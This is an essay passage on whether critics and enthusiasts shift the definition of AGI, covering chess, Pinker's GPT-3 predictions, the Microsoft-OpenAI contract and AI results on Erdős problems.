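Critics and enthusiasts accuse each other of changing the meaning of intelligence to suit their case. The complaint against the critics is older. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it, and the AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly joked that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the same complaint in its title. The article also describes a contract that depends on what counts as AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology change at that point.

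Critics usually reply that each test was only ever partial evidence. That reply is sound for chess. People had assumed that a strong player must have abilities that are useful elsewhere, and Deep Blue showed that a program could play superbly without them, so it was reasonable to give chess less weight afterwards.

The reply is most convincing when the critic gave it before the machine succeeded. ARC Prize did so for its games. The psychologist Steven Pinker did something similar for GPT-3 and its successors in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*… He doubted that larger models would avoid GPT-3's blunders, and added that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching AGI. Because he said this in advance, he can't be accused of moving the standard. But his doubt about the blunders was a separate prediction and has to be defended separately.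 Pinker also remarked that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, which he attributed to its inability to represent intentions. People now use language models for all three. A critic who was wrong about what machines would do should admit it, even if the test was never decisive.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the opposite accusation, that people who announce the arrival of AGI have weakened the term from its original meaning of robust and flexible competence in new situations to good results on benchmarks. This is unfair to the *Nature* article's definition. "Almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" is at least as demanding as Google DeepMind's 2025 wording, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, which requires only "most" of them. The accusation fits the article's evidence better, since much of that evidence came from familiar kinds of test.

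Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence is out of date. They discounted AI's proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some had stayed open only because they were obscure. But in May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which mathematicians had known about since 1946.

Both sides could make it harder to change their standards later by saying in advance which results would change their minds, and by checking that ordinary educated people would meet those standards. Chen and colleagues rightly use this check to reject demands for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which almost no one could meet. They reject a demand for instant learning on the same grounds. But nearly every adult meets a demand for lasting learning, which psychologists were already making in 1921.
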